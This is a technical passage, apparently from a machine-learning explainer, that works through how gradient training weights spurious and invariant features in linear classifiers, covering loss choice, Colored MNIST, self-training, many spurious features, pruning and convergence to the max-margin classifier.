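This is a special case of the general solution in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, in which the error along each eigenvector of the feature covariance matrix decays at a rate given by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are 2p, for the direction in which both weights rise, and 2(1 − p), for the direction in which one rises and the other falls.

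With the factor of ½ in the squared loss, the first steps under the two losses are the same size as well as in the same direction, so their times are comparable. For p = 0.9:

| Time t | w_sp, exponential loss | w_sp, squared loss | Weight ratio, exponential loss | Weight ratio, squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.068 | 0.46 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.000000001 | 0.26 | 0.000000001 |

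Under squared loss, the spurious weight rises to 0.34 at about t = 1.4 and then falls towards zero, while the invariant weight settles at 1. The weight ratio reaches 0.01 at about t = 20, compared with about t = 10^48 under exponential loss. The imbalance still matters because the slow rate is 2(1 − p). At p = 0.99, where the minority is one tenth the size, the ratio takes about ten times as long to reach 0.01, until about t = 196. Under exponential loss, the same change increases the time from 10^48 to 10^100.

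The two losses behave differently because only squared loss has a target for the margin. It is lowest when every point has a margin of exactly 1, so the majority's and minority's margins both end at 1. These margins, w_inv + w_sp and w_inv − w_sp, are equal only if the spurious weight is zero. Exponential loss goes to zero as long as both margins go to infinity, even if they stay a fixed distance apart. On the four points, that distance tends to ln(p/(1 − p)), or 2.20 at p = 0.9.

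In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues make this argument for a larger problem that adds Gaussian noise features to the four points. They prove that if there are more training points than features, a linear classifier with the same margin on every training point must use only the invariant feature. They therefore recommend losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it.

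Friedman and colleagues had criticised squared loss for the same property, that it penalises points that are "too correct", with margins above 1. In their experience it worked quite well, but not as well as losses that always fall as the margin grows. The two judgements are compatible because Friedman and colleagues wanted low error on data like the training data, while Puli and colleagues wanted a classifier that still works when the spurious correlation reverses. Squared loss has no drawback on the four points, because a single weight of 1 fits every label exactly. But real invariant features vary in strength from example to example, and there may be no linear classifier that gives every example the same margin.

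In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025) studied the extra training time that a minority group requires. For linear regression with squared loss, they start from the weights that fit only the majority and run gradient flow on all the data. They prove that shrinking the distance to the final weights to a fraction ε of its initial value takes at least ln(1/ε)/ρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix.

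The four points show how loose this lower bound can be. Gradient flow on the majority alone, starting from zero, ends with both weights at ½. From there, the distance to the final weights (1, 0) shrinks at the slow rate 2(1 − p), so it takes exactly ln(1/ε)/(2(1 − p)) to fall to a fraction ε of its initial value. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 that is 23 units of time, while the bound gives 2.6 because it uses the fast eigenvalue 2p. In both expressions, each further tenfold reduction adds a fixed amount of time, whereas under exponential loss, halving a small weight ratio roughly squares the time.

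### When the spurious feature is larger than the invariant one

So far B has mostly been 1. In that case, fitting the majority moves the weights in the direction (1, 1), and fitting the minority moves them in the direction (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so fitting one group doesn't change the other's margins, which is why the exact solution separates into two independent equations. When B is above 1, the directions become (1, B) and (1, −B), which partly oppose each other, so every step that fits the majority lowers the minority's margins.

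The minority margin w_inv − B · w_sp changes at the rate

(1 + B²) · m − (B² − 1) · M

At zero weights this equals 1 − B²(2p − 1). The classifier therefore gets the minority wrong at first whenever

B²(2p − 1) > 1

One factor of B comes from the gradient, because a larger feature has a larger effect on the loss and its weight grows faster. The other comes from the prediction, where the classifier multiplies that weight by the feature. The threshold for B is 1.12 at p = 0.9 and 2.24 at p = 0.6. If B does not exceed the threshold, the minority margin is not negative at the first step and never becomes negative later, because the slope of the path only falls.

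Take B = 2 and p = 0.9. The minority margin falls to −0.43 at about t = 0.7, then recovers, and it becomes positive at about t = 3.1. During that time the classifier labels every cow on sand a camel. The phase cannot last long, however large the spurious feature is. Under gradient flow, it ends before

t = (1 − √((1 − p)/p)) / (2(1 − p))

for every B, which is 3.3 at p = 0.9 and 45 at p = 0.99.

Bachoc and colleagues describe how the majority similarly dominates early in training for a general class of losses with well-behaved minima. If the minority contributes little enough to the total loss, a small step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss almost everywhere in weight space. The exceptions are near points where the gradient of the majority's loss is zero. There, a step that reduces the total loss without reducing the majority's loss cannot increase the minority's.

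Late in training, the size of the spurious feature matters much less. At the balance point, the feature's contribution to the output, B · w_sp, equals half the log-odds for every B. With p = 0.9, the spurious weight settles at 0.55 when B = 2, compared with 1.10 when B = 1, but the feature is twice as large, so its effect on a training point is the same.

When the spurious feature is much smaller than the invariant one, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight still tends to zero, but it barely changes in any feasible run. The path approaches the balance point like exp(−B² · w_inv), so for B = 0.1 the invariant weight must reach the hundreds before the spurious weight levels off, and the invariant weight grows only like ln t. Until then, the two weights grow together. Their ratio starts at B(2p − 1), which is 0.08 for p = 0.9, and is still 0.078 when the invariant weight reaches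 10.

Fazla and Hashemi give a first-step condition for neural networks that looks different. In their notation it is

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where α is the agreement rate and β_s and β_c are the "strengths" of the spurious and core features. When it holds, the expected loss on minority examples rises at the start of training while the expected loss on majority examples falls. The condition has no square because the strengths are not feature sizes. They are coefficients in the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a linear classifier the kernel of two examples is the product of their invariant features plus the product of their spurious features. On the four points this makes β_c = 1 and β_s = B², and the condition becomes B²(2p − 1) > 1, exactly as above.

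Fazla and Hashemi also prove a version in which each example has its own feature strengths, and there β does act as a feature size. If the strengths are the same across examples, the condition reduces to β_s²(2α − 1) > β_c², which again agrees.

Their toy experiment mixes the two meanings. They train a linear model on inputs of size β_c and β_s but compare the results with the unsquared condition, and they report that the model's behaviour changes where that condition predicts. For a linear model that starts from zero, the change must come at the squared condition. With an agreement rate of 0.6, the unsquared condition requires the spurious feature to be five times as large as the core feature, but 2.24 times is enough. At three times the size, the first step changes the minority margin in proportion to 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8, which is the wrong direction. The two boundaries almost coincide when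 the agreement rate is close to 1 (1.01 and 1.02 times at a rate of 0.99), so they would be hard to tell apart on strongly correlated datasets.

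## Can the spurious feature win, so that the invariant-to-spurious ratio goes to zero?

Yes. If the ground matches the label in every training photograph and the animal's shape is sometimes misleading, the invariant-to-spurious ratio w_inv/w_sp goes to zero. To see this, exchange the two features in the four-point dataset. Let the spurious feature always equal the label (so B = 1), and let the invariant feature agree with the label at a rate q below 1, in training and at test alike. The average exponential loss is then

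L = q · exp(−(w_sp + w_inv)) + (1 − q) · exp(−(w_sp − w_inv))

This is the earlier loss with the two weights exchanged and q in place of p. The invariant weight therefore levels off at its half log-odds, ½ ln(q/(1 − q)), while the spurious weight grows like ln t. For large t,

w_inv/w_sp ≈ ln(q/(1 − q)) / (2 ln t)

With q = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the weight is 1.10 on the shape and 6.40 on the ground. The weight that grows without bound is the one on whichever feature is always right in the training data, whether invariant or spurious.

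If every test cow stands on sand and every test camel on grass, this classifier gets every photograph wrong, however long it has trained. The same reversal caused no errors for the classifier trained on the original dataset, where shape was the perfect feature. Testing on held-out photographs like the training ones does not reveal this failure, because the classifier gets all of those right.

The spurious feature only has to predict the label perfectly in the training sample. If the ground predicts it correctly 99% of the time in general, a sample of 100 photographs still has a 37% chance of containing no exception. If the shape predicts the wrong label for even one photograph in such a sample, the ground gets the growing weight.

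### The four combinations

Either feature can be perfect or imperfect, which gives four cases. They have a common solution if the features are independent given the label, because the average exponential loss is then a product with one factor for each feature:

L = [q · exp(−w_inv) + (1 − q) · exp(w_inv)] · [p · exp(−B · w_sp) + (1 − p) · exp(B · w_sp)]

Let a = ½ ln(q/(1 − q)) and b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) be the two half log-odds. Dividing one flow equation by the other gives the path of the weights:

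dw_sp/dw_inv = B · tanh(b − B · w_sp) / tanh(a − w_inv)

A perfect feature has infinite half log-odds, the tanh of which is 1. If only one feature is perfect, the weights behave as described above. If both are imperfect, w_inv converges to a and w_sp to b/B. If both are perfect, the slope is always B, so a classifier that starts from zero keeps the same weight ratio throughout training.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy after unlimited training when the ground has its usual size but always points the wrong way.

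| Invariant feature | Spurious feature | Limit of w_inv/w_sp | Accuracy if the ground always misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| perfect | right at rate p | infinity | 100% |
| right at rate q | perfect | 0 | 0% |
| right at rate q | right at rate p | B · ln(q/(1 − q)) / ln(p/(1 − p)) | q if q > p, 0% if q < p |
| perfect | perfect | 1/B | 100% if B < 1, 0% if B > 1 |

The spurious share fades away only in the first row. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* calls the case in that row one of the most canonical, while Nagarajan and colleagues place most earlier explanations of spurious-feature reliance in the last two rows.

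The agreement rates in the table are for the inputs the classifier receives, so they may not reveal a rule that combines those inputs to predict the label perfectly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a label that depends only on whether two inputs differ. Each of these inputs alone agrees with the label half the time, so its log-odds are zero. A third, spurious input usually agrees with the label. The best linear classifier on these data puts no weight on the first two inputs.

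LaBonte and Muthukumar instead train a two-layer neural network, which can represent the rule. They prove that if the minority share shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule if the spurious input were absent. For a constant minority share, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the rule without forgetting the spurious input.

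### Colored MNIST

The best-known example with two imperfect features is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped the label of a random 25% of the images. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

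*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two values, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. Averaged over the two training environments, the digit value matches the label 75% of the time and the colour value 85%. Under exponential loss with B = 1, the weights converge to the half log-odds, which are 0.55 for the digit and 0.87 for the colour. The ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight rises from 1.4 at the start of training to 1.58 at the end, so training longer slightly increases reliance on colour. Late in training, the distance to the final weights shrinks like exp(−0.62t), far faster than the logarithmic decay on the four-point dataset.

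Kamath and colleagues work out the best predictor for squared loss. It is equivalent to a linear classifier with weights of 0.29 on the digit and 0.60 on the colour, a colour-to-digit ratio of 2.06. The choice of loss changes the ratio, but the colour has the larger weight either way. Whenever digit and colour disagree, the classifier follows the colour, so it is wrong on 90% of the test images.

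The neural network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the full images did almost as badly, scoring 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. A classifier that used only colour would get 85% and 10%. No general rule can beat 85% on the training environments, so the network must have partly memorised individual images. The same kind of network trained on grey images reached 73.0% at test.

Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colour after flipping the labels, so it carries information about which labels they flipped. If they had coloured the images to match the original labels and then flipped the labels, the colour would still agree with the final label more often than not, but it would add nothing to what the digit already shows. The two features would no longer be independent given the label, and the best weight on the colour would be zero. Noisy labels therefore favour a spurious feature only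 if it helps to predict the noise.

In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the digit is the stronger feature. It predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while the colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The ordinary classifier then follows the digit, and reversing the colour does not reduce its accuracy. But it becomes less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones, and its squared loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28.

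### Learning from its own guesses

So far every training point has had a label. In *self-training*, a classifier learns from labelled *source* data, then predicts labels for new *target* data and trains on those labels. If the predicted label is the sign of the output h(x), the exponential loss of a point becomes exp(−|h(x)|). Moving outputs further from zero, in either direction, lowers this loss. Self-training can therefore strengthen whichever feature already dominates the predictions.

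Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, analyse a case where both features predict the label perfectly in the source data. The invariant feature equals the label times a margin γ along one direction and contains only noise in its other directions. The spurious feature has d_sp coordinates, which all equal the label in the source data but are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_sp in the target data.

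In the source data, the spurious coordinates act together like a single feature of size √d_sp. Ordinary training therefore gives a weight ratio w_sp/w_inv of √d_sp/γ, as in the last row of the table. In the paper's running example, γ = 0.5, d_sp = 20 and σ_sp = 1, so the ratio is 8.9. The paper's formula then gives an accuracy of about 52% on the target data, barely better than guessing.

Self-training starts from this classifier. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on the target data and then rescales the weight vector to length 1. Garg and colleagues prove two results about where it ends:

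- If σ_sp ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 1/(2√σ_sp), only the spurious weight survives and target accuracy is 50%.
- If γ ≥ σ_sp, only the invariant weight survives and target accuracy is 100%.

The paper's informal version of the first condition has a different bound, but the two bounds are equal when σ_sp = 1. The running example is exactly at the boundary of the first condition. In the paper's simulation of this example, self-training produced a slightly worse classifier than the one it started from.

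The two conditions leave a gap, which at σ_sp = 1 runs from γ = 0.5 to γ = 1, and a short calculation mostly fills it. On a target point the output is γ · w_inv · y + σ_sp · w_sp · z, where z is standard Gaussian noise. When almost all the weight is on the spurious direction, the outputs are spread around zero, and widening the spread lowers the loss. Moving a little weight to the invariant direction widens the spread only if γ exceeds σ_sp. Otherwise, small steps cannot escape the spurious direction. With 20 spurious dimensions, ordinary training leaves the classifier so close to the spurious direction that self-training from there fails until γ rises to just below 1.

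### How good the start must be

Self-training removes the spurious weight if the starting classifier's weight ratio w_sp/w_inv is below a threshold, and removes the invariant weight if the ratio is above it. For γ = 0.5 and σ_sp = 1, the pulls on the two weights balance at a ratio of about 0.36. A classifier with that ratio is about 92% accurate on the target data, compared with 52% for one produced by ordinary training.

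Chen, Wei and colleagues had already proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) that a good enough start is sufficient in a broader setting. Their spurious features are also Gaussian noise in the target data, but their invariant features can come from a mixture of several smooth, single-peaked distributions. The theorem requires these distributions to be well separated. It also requires the starting classifier to have a low loss on the target data and spurious weights that contribute little to its output. Self-training then shrinks the spurious weights to any small size ε in a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε), so halving a small spurious weight takes a fixed number of steps.

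The proof relies on the shape of exp(−|h(x)|). The curve is convex away from zero, so random variation in the output raises the average loss. Reducing the spurious weight lowers that loss, so confident predictions push the weight down. The curve peaks at zero, so more variation near zero lowers the average loss, and unconfident predictions push the spurious weight up.

Chen and colleagues give two counterexamples that show why the theorem needs its assumptions. In the first, the classifier ignores the invariant feature, so its outputs are noise around zero and the spurious weight grows. The second is more worrying because the classifier starts with a low loss. It classifies most points correctly with extreme confidence but has low confidence on a few. The high-confidence points contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the few low-confidence points determine its direction, and the spurious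 weight grows again. The theorem excludes this case by requiring distributions smooth enough that some points always have intermediate confidence.

Their experiments with neural networks showed the same dependence on the starting classifier. In a ten-class version of coloured digits, the colour matched the label in 95% of the source images and was random in the target images. Self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When they increased the share of matching source images to 97%, target accuracy started at only 72%, and self-training lowered it to 67%. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour perfectly matched gender in the source data, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%.

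Garg and colleagues found that self-training raised mean target accuracy across eight image benchmarks from 48.9% after ordinary training to 57.0%, so their failing example was not typical of the datasets they tried. *Contrastive pretraining*, which learns features by bringing altered copies of the same image close together, reached 62.4% alone and 67.6% when followed by self-training. In their theory, the extra gain comes from a better starting point, because contrastive pretraining amplifies the invariant feature more than the spurious one.

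Chen and colleagues use exp(−|h(x)|) as a stand-in for prediction entropy, which is low when the classifier is confident. Minimising entropy has since become the dominant way to adapt a model to unlabelled data as they arrive, according to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026). Many of these methods skip high-entropy inputs as unreliable. But a classifier can be confident because of an image's background. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that entropy-based adaptation can lower performance on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird.

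Chen and colleagues recommended self-training on large, diverse unlabelled datasets, but more balanced unlabelled data do not always help when a separate teacher guesses the labels. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) trained strong image models on labels guessed by weaker ones. When the weak teacher had learned from data with few or no minority examples, the student's gain over its teacher shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. The teacher's guesses stay fixed, whereas the classifier Chen and colleagues analyse relabels the data after every step and so can correct its earlier mistakes.

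## What changes when there are many spurious features?

The ratio of each spurious weight to the invariant weight still goes to zero, but together the spurious features can outweigh the invariant one for a very long time. A photograph of a cow, for example, may show grass, a fence, a barn and daylight, all of which usually go with cows. With fifteen such features, each matching the label 90% of the time, the classifier misclassifies a cow for which all fifteen point to the wrong label until about t = 3 × 10^10, or 30 trillion gradient steps of size 0.001.

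Park and colleagues proved the limit for data with one invariant feature, which always equals the label, and D spurious features, which take values +1 and −1. Each spurious feature equals the label with probability p above 0.5, independently of the others.

### The loss becomes a product

The margin of a training point is w_inv plus or minus each spurious weight, with a plus sign where the feature agrees with the label. The exponential turns this sum into a product, and because the features are independent, each factor can take its own average:

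L = exp(−w_inv) · g(w_1) · g(w_2) · … · g(w_D), where g(w) = p · exp(−w) + (1 − p) · exp(w)

The flow equations are then

dw_inv/dt = L

dw_i/dt = L · (p · exp(−w_i) − (1 − p) · exp(w_i)) / g(w_i)

Dividing the second by the first removes L, and all the other spurious features with it:

dw_i/dw_inv = tanh(w* − w_i)

This is the same path as with a single spurious feature, and w* is again half the log-odds. If training starts from zero, each spurious weight has the same value when the invariant weight reaches 5, whether there is one spurious feature or a thousand.

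The factor g is smallest at w*, where it equals 2√(p(1 − p)), so exp(w_inv) grows at a rate of at least (2√(p(1 − p)))^D. The invariant weight therefore goes to infinity, every spurious weight converges to w* along the path, and every ratio w_i/w_inv goes to zero. If the features have different agreement rates, each spurious weight converges to half the log-odds of its own agreement rate.

Park and colleagues find the same limit by setting dw_i/dt to zero. This argument is slightly incomplete, because dw_i/dt also shrinks toward zero as the loss does. A weight could in principle stall before reaching w*, but the path equation rules this out.

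### How much the extra features slow training

When all weights start from zero, the spurious weights stay equal to one another. Substituting the path into the flow gives a single equation for the invariant weight:

d(exp(w_inv))/dt = (4p(1 − p) + (2p − 1)² · exp(−2w_inv))^(D/2)

The right side starts at 1 and falls towards (2√(p(1 − p)))^D. For p = 0.9 and D = 15, this limit is 0.6^15, or about 0.00047. Late in training, the invariant weight therefore takes about 2,100 times as long to reach any given value as it would with no spurious features, and about 1,300 times as long as with one. The time needed for each ratio to reach 0.01 rises from about 10^48 to about 10^51.

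The slowdown occurs because the invariant weight grows at a rate equal to the average loss, and the spurious features reduce that loss. The better they predict the training labels, the more they reduce it. At t = 10, the loss is 0.091 with no spurious features and 0.013 with fifteen.

With D spurious features and weights that start from zero, Park and colleagues' bounds on the invariant weight become

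ln(1 + (2√(p(1 − p)))^D · t) ≤ w_inv ≤ ln(1 + (p + √(p(1 − p)))^D · t)

At p = 0.9, D = 15 and t = 1,000,000, the invariant weight is 6.17, with a lower bound of 6.16 and an upper bound of 16.6. The upper bound is loose because p + √(p(1 − p)) is greater than 1, which would let the weight grow faster than it does without spurious features. The weight can't grow that fast because g never exceeds 1 on the path from zero, so ln(1 + t), which is 13.8 here, is a simpler and tighter upper bound.

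For positive starting weights, their lower bound on each ratio as p approaches 1 at a fixed time is

w_i(0) / ln(exp(w_inv(0)) + t · exp(−S))

where S is the sum of the starting spurious weights. This bound greatly understates the reliance. If fifteen spurious weights and the invariant weight all start at 0.1, the bound at t = 1,000 is about 0.018, but the true limit is 1, because the slope of the path tends to 1 and all the weights rise together. With two or more spurious features, the proof loses most of the ratio by replacing g for the other features with its minimum. That minimum goes to zero as p approaches 1, whereas g itself does not at a fixed time.

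### Fifteen features that are right 90% of the time

With D = 15 and p = 0.9, the spurious weights eventually sum to about 15 × 1.10 = 16.5. A point whose spurious features are all wrong has margin w_inv minus the sum of the spurious weights. This margin is negative from the start and becomes positive only when the invariant weight exceeds that sum. Since exp(16.5) is about 3^15 and the late growth rate is 0.6^15, this happens at about t = 3^15 / 0.6^15 = 5^15, or about 3 × 10^10.

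The last column of the table below gives accuracy on test data in which each spurious feature is set by a coin toss, the test environment that Park and colleagues use.

| Time t | w_inv | Each w_sp | w_sp/w_inv | Sum of the 15 spurious weights | Accuracy with random spurious features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 2.8 | 69.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 11.4 | 69.6% |
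| 1,000,000 | 6.17 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 16.4 | 94.1% |
| 10^9 | 13.06 | 1.10 | 0.084 | 16.5 | 99.95% |
| 10^11 | 17.67 | 1.10 | 0.062 | 16.5 | 100% |

Spurious weights can be large in total even when each is small relative to the invariant weight. At t = 1,000,000, each spurious weight is less than a fifth of the invariant weight, but together they are 2.7 times as large.

Accuracy rises in steps because each point's margin depends on how many of its spurious features disagree with its label. If k of the fifteen disagree, the classifier gets the point wrong when (2k − 15) · w_sp exceeds w_inv. Until about t = 36,000, this happens whenever nine or more disagree, which is true of 30% of test points but only about three in a million training points. Training accuracy is therefore almost perfect throughout. With a single spurious feature of the same size and agreement rate, the classifier makes no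 errors on either set.

Fazla and Hashemi extended their first-step condition for neural networks to several independent spurious features. The expected loss on an example rises at first exactly when its conflicting spurious features together outweigh the core feature plus the agreeing spurious features. Each spurious feature counts in proportion to its strength times 2α − 1, where α is its agreement rate. For the fifteen features here, with k of them conflicting, the condition is 0.8k > 1 + 0.8(15 − k), which again requires at least nine conflicting features.

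When the number of spurious features, D, is large, the classifier takes a time of about (1/(2(1 − p)))^D to get the fully misleading point right. Each additional spurious feature multiplies this time by 5 at p = 0.9 and by 50 at p = 0.99. With fifteen spurious features, the time is about 3 × 10^25 at p = 0.99. With the same number at p = 0.6, the spurious weights add up to only about 3, and the exact time is about 22.

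These times depend heavily on the spurious features being independent. If the fifteen features were exact copies of one another, so that grass, fence and daylight always appeared together, they would act like one feature of size √15. Their weights would add up to 1.10 instead of 16.5, and the classifier would get the misleading points right before t = 3.3. The total is larger for independent features because each supplies separate evidence. When fifteen independent features agree, the odds that they are right are 9^15 to 1, and the invariant weight has to grow large enough to outweigh that evidence. The features of real photographs presumably lie somewhere between independent and identical.

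The combined effect of the features also depends on how they change at test time. If they vary independently, most of their contributions cancel, and the combined effect is typically about √15 × 1.10, or 4.3. This is why accuracy in the table reaches 94% long before the invariant weight reaches 16.5. If a change reverses all the features at once, such as moving every cow indoors, their contributions don't cancel.

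### The simulation

Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier with D = 15 while varying p from 0.6 to 0.99. They used logistic loss, batches of 1,024 points and 500 passes through the training data, and averaged the results over 15 random seeds. The ratio of the mean spurious weight to the invariant weight rose towards 1 as p approached 1. They conclude that under strong correlation the spurious features contribute to the prediction almost as much as the invariant one.

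The exact path under exponential loss gives the same pattern, since the ratio again starts at 2p − 1 and extra features slow its fall. But the simulation compares agreement rates after a fixed amount of training, so it does not test whether the ratio goes to zero or how fast. Its description also omits the step size and the number of training points, so the 500 passes can't be converted into a time t. Logistic loss does not factorise, so the exact solution applies only approximately.

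### What the ratio implies for pruning

Park and colleagues wanted the weight ratio for *pruning*, which removes weights from a trained network. In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) had reported that even networks that focus on spurious correlations contain unbiased subnetworks. Park and colleagues argue that ordinary training data are a poor guide to finding these subnetworks.

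Their argument uses the linear classifier above. Suppose that pruning keeps the invariant weight with probability π_inv and spurious weight i with probability π_i, and let r_i be the weight ratio w_i/w_inv. They prove that

training error ≤ 2 exp(−2(π_inv + (2p − 1) · Σ r_i π_i)² / (1 + 4 Σ r_i²))

test error ≤ 2 exp(−2 π_inv² / (1 + 4 Σ r_i²))

where the spurious features are random at test time. Keeping more spurious weights lowers the first bound and leaves the second unchanged. If the ratios were zero, the two bounds would be equal.

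This is weaker than it looks, because a gap between two upper bounds does not prove a gap between the errors. For the fifteen features at t = 1,000, the test bound is about 1.8 even if pruning always keeps the invariant weight, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Keeping the spurious weights also does not reduce training error, since the invariant weight alone classifies every training point correctly.

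At t = 1,000, the exponential training loss is about 0.0003 with all the weights and 0.26 with the invariant weight alone. A pruning method that minimises this loss will therefore tend to keep spurious weights, so the conclusion seems right even though the bounds don't establish it.

The second theorem shows that the training bound equals the test bound once enough counterexamples are added to the training data to make each spurious feature right half the time. For p = 0.9, counterexamples to each feature must make up 44% of the mixture. The practical method imitates this in three stages. It first trains a deliberately biased network and treats the images that network misclassifies as likely counterexamples. It then oversamples those images while learning which weights to remove, and finally trains the remaining weights further.

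The method also gives more similar internal representations to images that share a label but differ in their spurious features. The linear example shows why this might help. With D = 15 and p = 0.9, two training points with the same label have an average cosine similarity of 0.66, while a training point and a test point with the same label average only 0.06.

Ordinary training reached 62.4% accuracy on balanced test data when only 0.5% of the coloured-digit training images were counterexamples, meaning images that broke the link between digit and colour. Zhang and colleagues' pruning method reached 61.0%, and Park and colleagues' method reached 93.4%. Much of the improvement came from oversampling. In a separate comparison with 1% counterexamples, pruning raised accuracy from 43.1% to 50.3%, oversampling without pruning raised it to 73.2%, and the two together raised it to 84.8%.

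*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) found that pruning helps much less with two spurious features than with one. Their method learns which parts of a network to remove and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. On digits with one background colour that matched the label in 99% of the training images, pruning raised accuracy from 88.9% to 96.1%. On digits with one colour on the left half of the background and another on the right, the unpruned network scored 97.2% when only the right-hand colour was misleading, 30.3% when only the left-hand one was, and 5.2% when both were. Pruning raised the last figure only to 7.7%, and further training raised it to 13.7%. De Moura Matos and colleagues attribute this to the compounding effects of multiple biases.

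### The assumption behind the proof

The loss factorises because Park and colleagues average it over the whole distribution, in which every combination of spurious values occurs. Fifteen features give 32,768 combinations, some far more common than others. At p = 0.9, all fifteen features agree with the label for 21% of points, and all fifteen disagree with it for one point in 10^15.

The limit depends on even the rarest combination of right and wrong features. When each feature's weight is half its log-odds, the points where the feature is wrong contribute as much to the loss as the points where it is right. Every combination therefore has the same share of the loss, 1/32,768, including the one that makes up only one point in 10^15.

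A training set of a million points would contain about three with nine or more wrong features, and almost certainly none with all fifteen wrong. Park and colleagues therefore state the limit for infinite data and sufficient training time. When a finite sample is missing some combinations, the loss is no longer this product, and the spurious weights may keep growing along with the invariant one.

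## Does the result hold for high-dimensional invariant features?

The result holds for high-dimensional invariant features as long as the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight. The shape of a cow is a pattern spread over thousands of inputs, so the invariant weight becomes a vector w_inv, and each photograph has its own invariant contribution to the margin, y(w_inv · x_inv). That contribution grows like ln t on every training point. The spurious contribution, B · w_sp, grows much more slowly, and in the simplest case it levels off at half the log-odds, as it does on the four-point dataset.

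### Convergence to the max-margin classifier

The general theorem comes from Soudry and colleagues. On any linearly separable dataset, under exponential or logistic loss, gradient descent with small enough steps gives

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the max-margin classifier. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The norm of the weights therefore grows like ln t, and their direction converges to that of ŵ.

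Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved the same limit in parallel in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, with a slower bound on the rate. They also covered data that no linear classifier separates. For such data, the weights grow without bound along the max-margin direction of the separable part and converge to finite values in the directions that the rest of the data spans.

The limit is the max-margin classifier because the points with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. If a training point has margin m under ŵ, its actual margin late in training is about m · ln t, so its loss is about t^(−m). The points with the smallest m, which is 1, are the *support vectors*. At t = 10,000, a point with m = 1.5 contributes about a hundredth as much to the gradient as a support vector, and its total contribution over all later time is finite. The unlimited growth of the weights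 therefore comes entirely from the support vectors, and the final direction is a combination of them with non-negative coefficients.

For gradient flow on exponential loss, Soudry and colleagues give a short proof that the error r(t) = w(t) − ŵ ln t − w̃ stays bounded. They choose the fixed vector w̃ so that the support vectors' contributions to the negative gradient at w̃ add up to ŵ. The support vectors then never increase the length of r. The other points can increase its square at a rate of at most a constant times t^(−θ), where θ is the smallest margin among them. Since θ is above 1, the total increase is finite.

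The direction converges slowly because the residual does not shrink, and its share of the weight vector falls only because ŵ · ln t grows. The loss falls like 1/t, so the direction improves only with the logarithm of the loss. On the four-point dataset with p = 0.9, reducing the weight ratio to 0.1 requires reducing the training loss to about 0.00001. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), rescaling the gradient as it shrinks improves the margin's convergence rate from 1/ln t to 1/t.

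Bao (2026) proved in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that the weights roughly align with the max-margin direction sooner than the asymptotic rate suggests. Let γ be the smallest margin under a max-margin classifier of length 1, with the data scaled to length at most 1. The guarantee covers alignment up to a cosine of roughly γ. On the four-point dataset with B = 1, γ is 0.71 and the cosine exceeds that from the first step, so the guarantee adds nothing there.

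### What the agreement rate can change

The max-margin classifier depends on which points are in the dataset, not on how many copies of each there are, because a second copy only repeats a constraint. On the four-point dataset, ŵ therefore ignores the spurious feature for every p below 1, even if only one photograph in a million belongs to the minority. At p = 1 the minority's constraint disappears, and the ratio w_sp/w_inv jumps from 0 to B.

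The agreement rate p affects only the residual. When the support vectors span the data, Soudry and colleagues show that the residual settles where each support vector's remaining pull equals its coefficient in ŵ. On the four points, majority and minority each have a coefficient of ½:

p · exp(−(ρ_inv + B · ρ_sp)) = ½

(1 − p) · exp(−(ρ_inv − B · ρ_sp)) = ½

Dividing one equation by the other gives B · ρ_sp = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), the half log-odds again.

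This separates Nagarajan and colleagues' two causes of spurious-feature reliance. A geometric skew puts a spurious component into ŵ, and that component grows with the rest of the weights. A statistical skew puts one into ρ, and its share of the weights shrinks like 1/ln t. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses both terms and observes that a linear classifier trained for finitely many steps on a finite sample depends on the spurious feature because of both skews.

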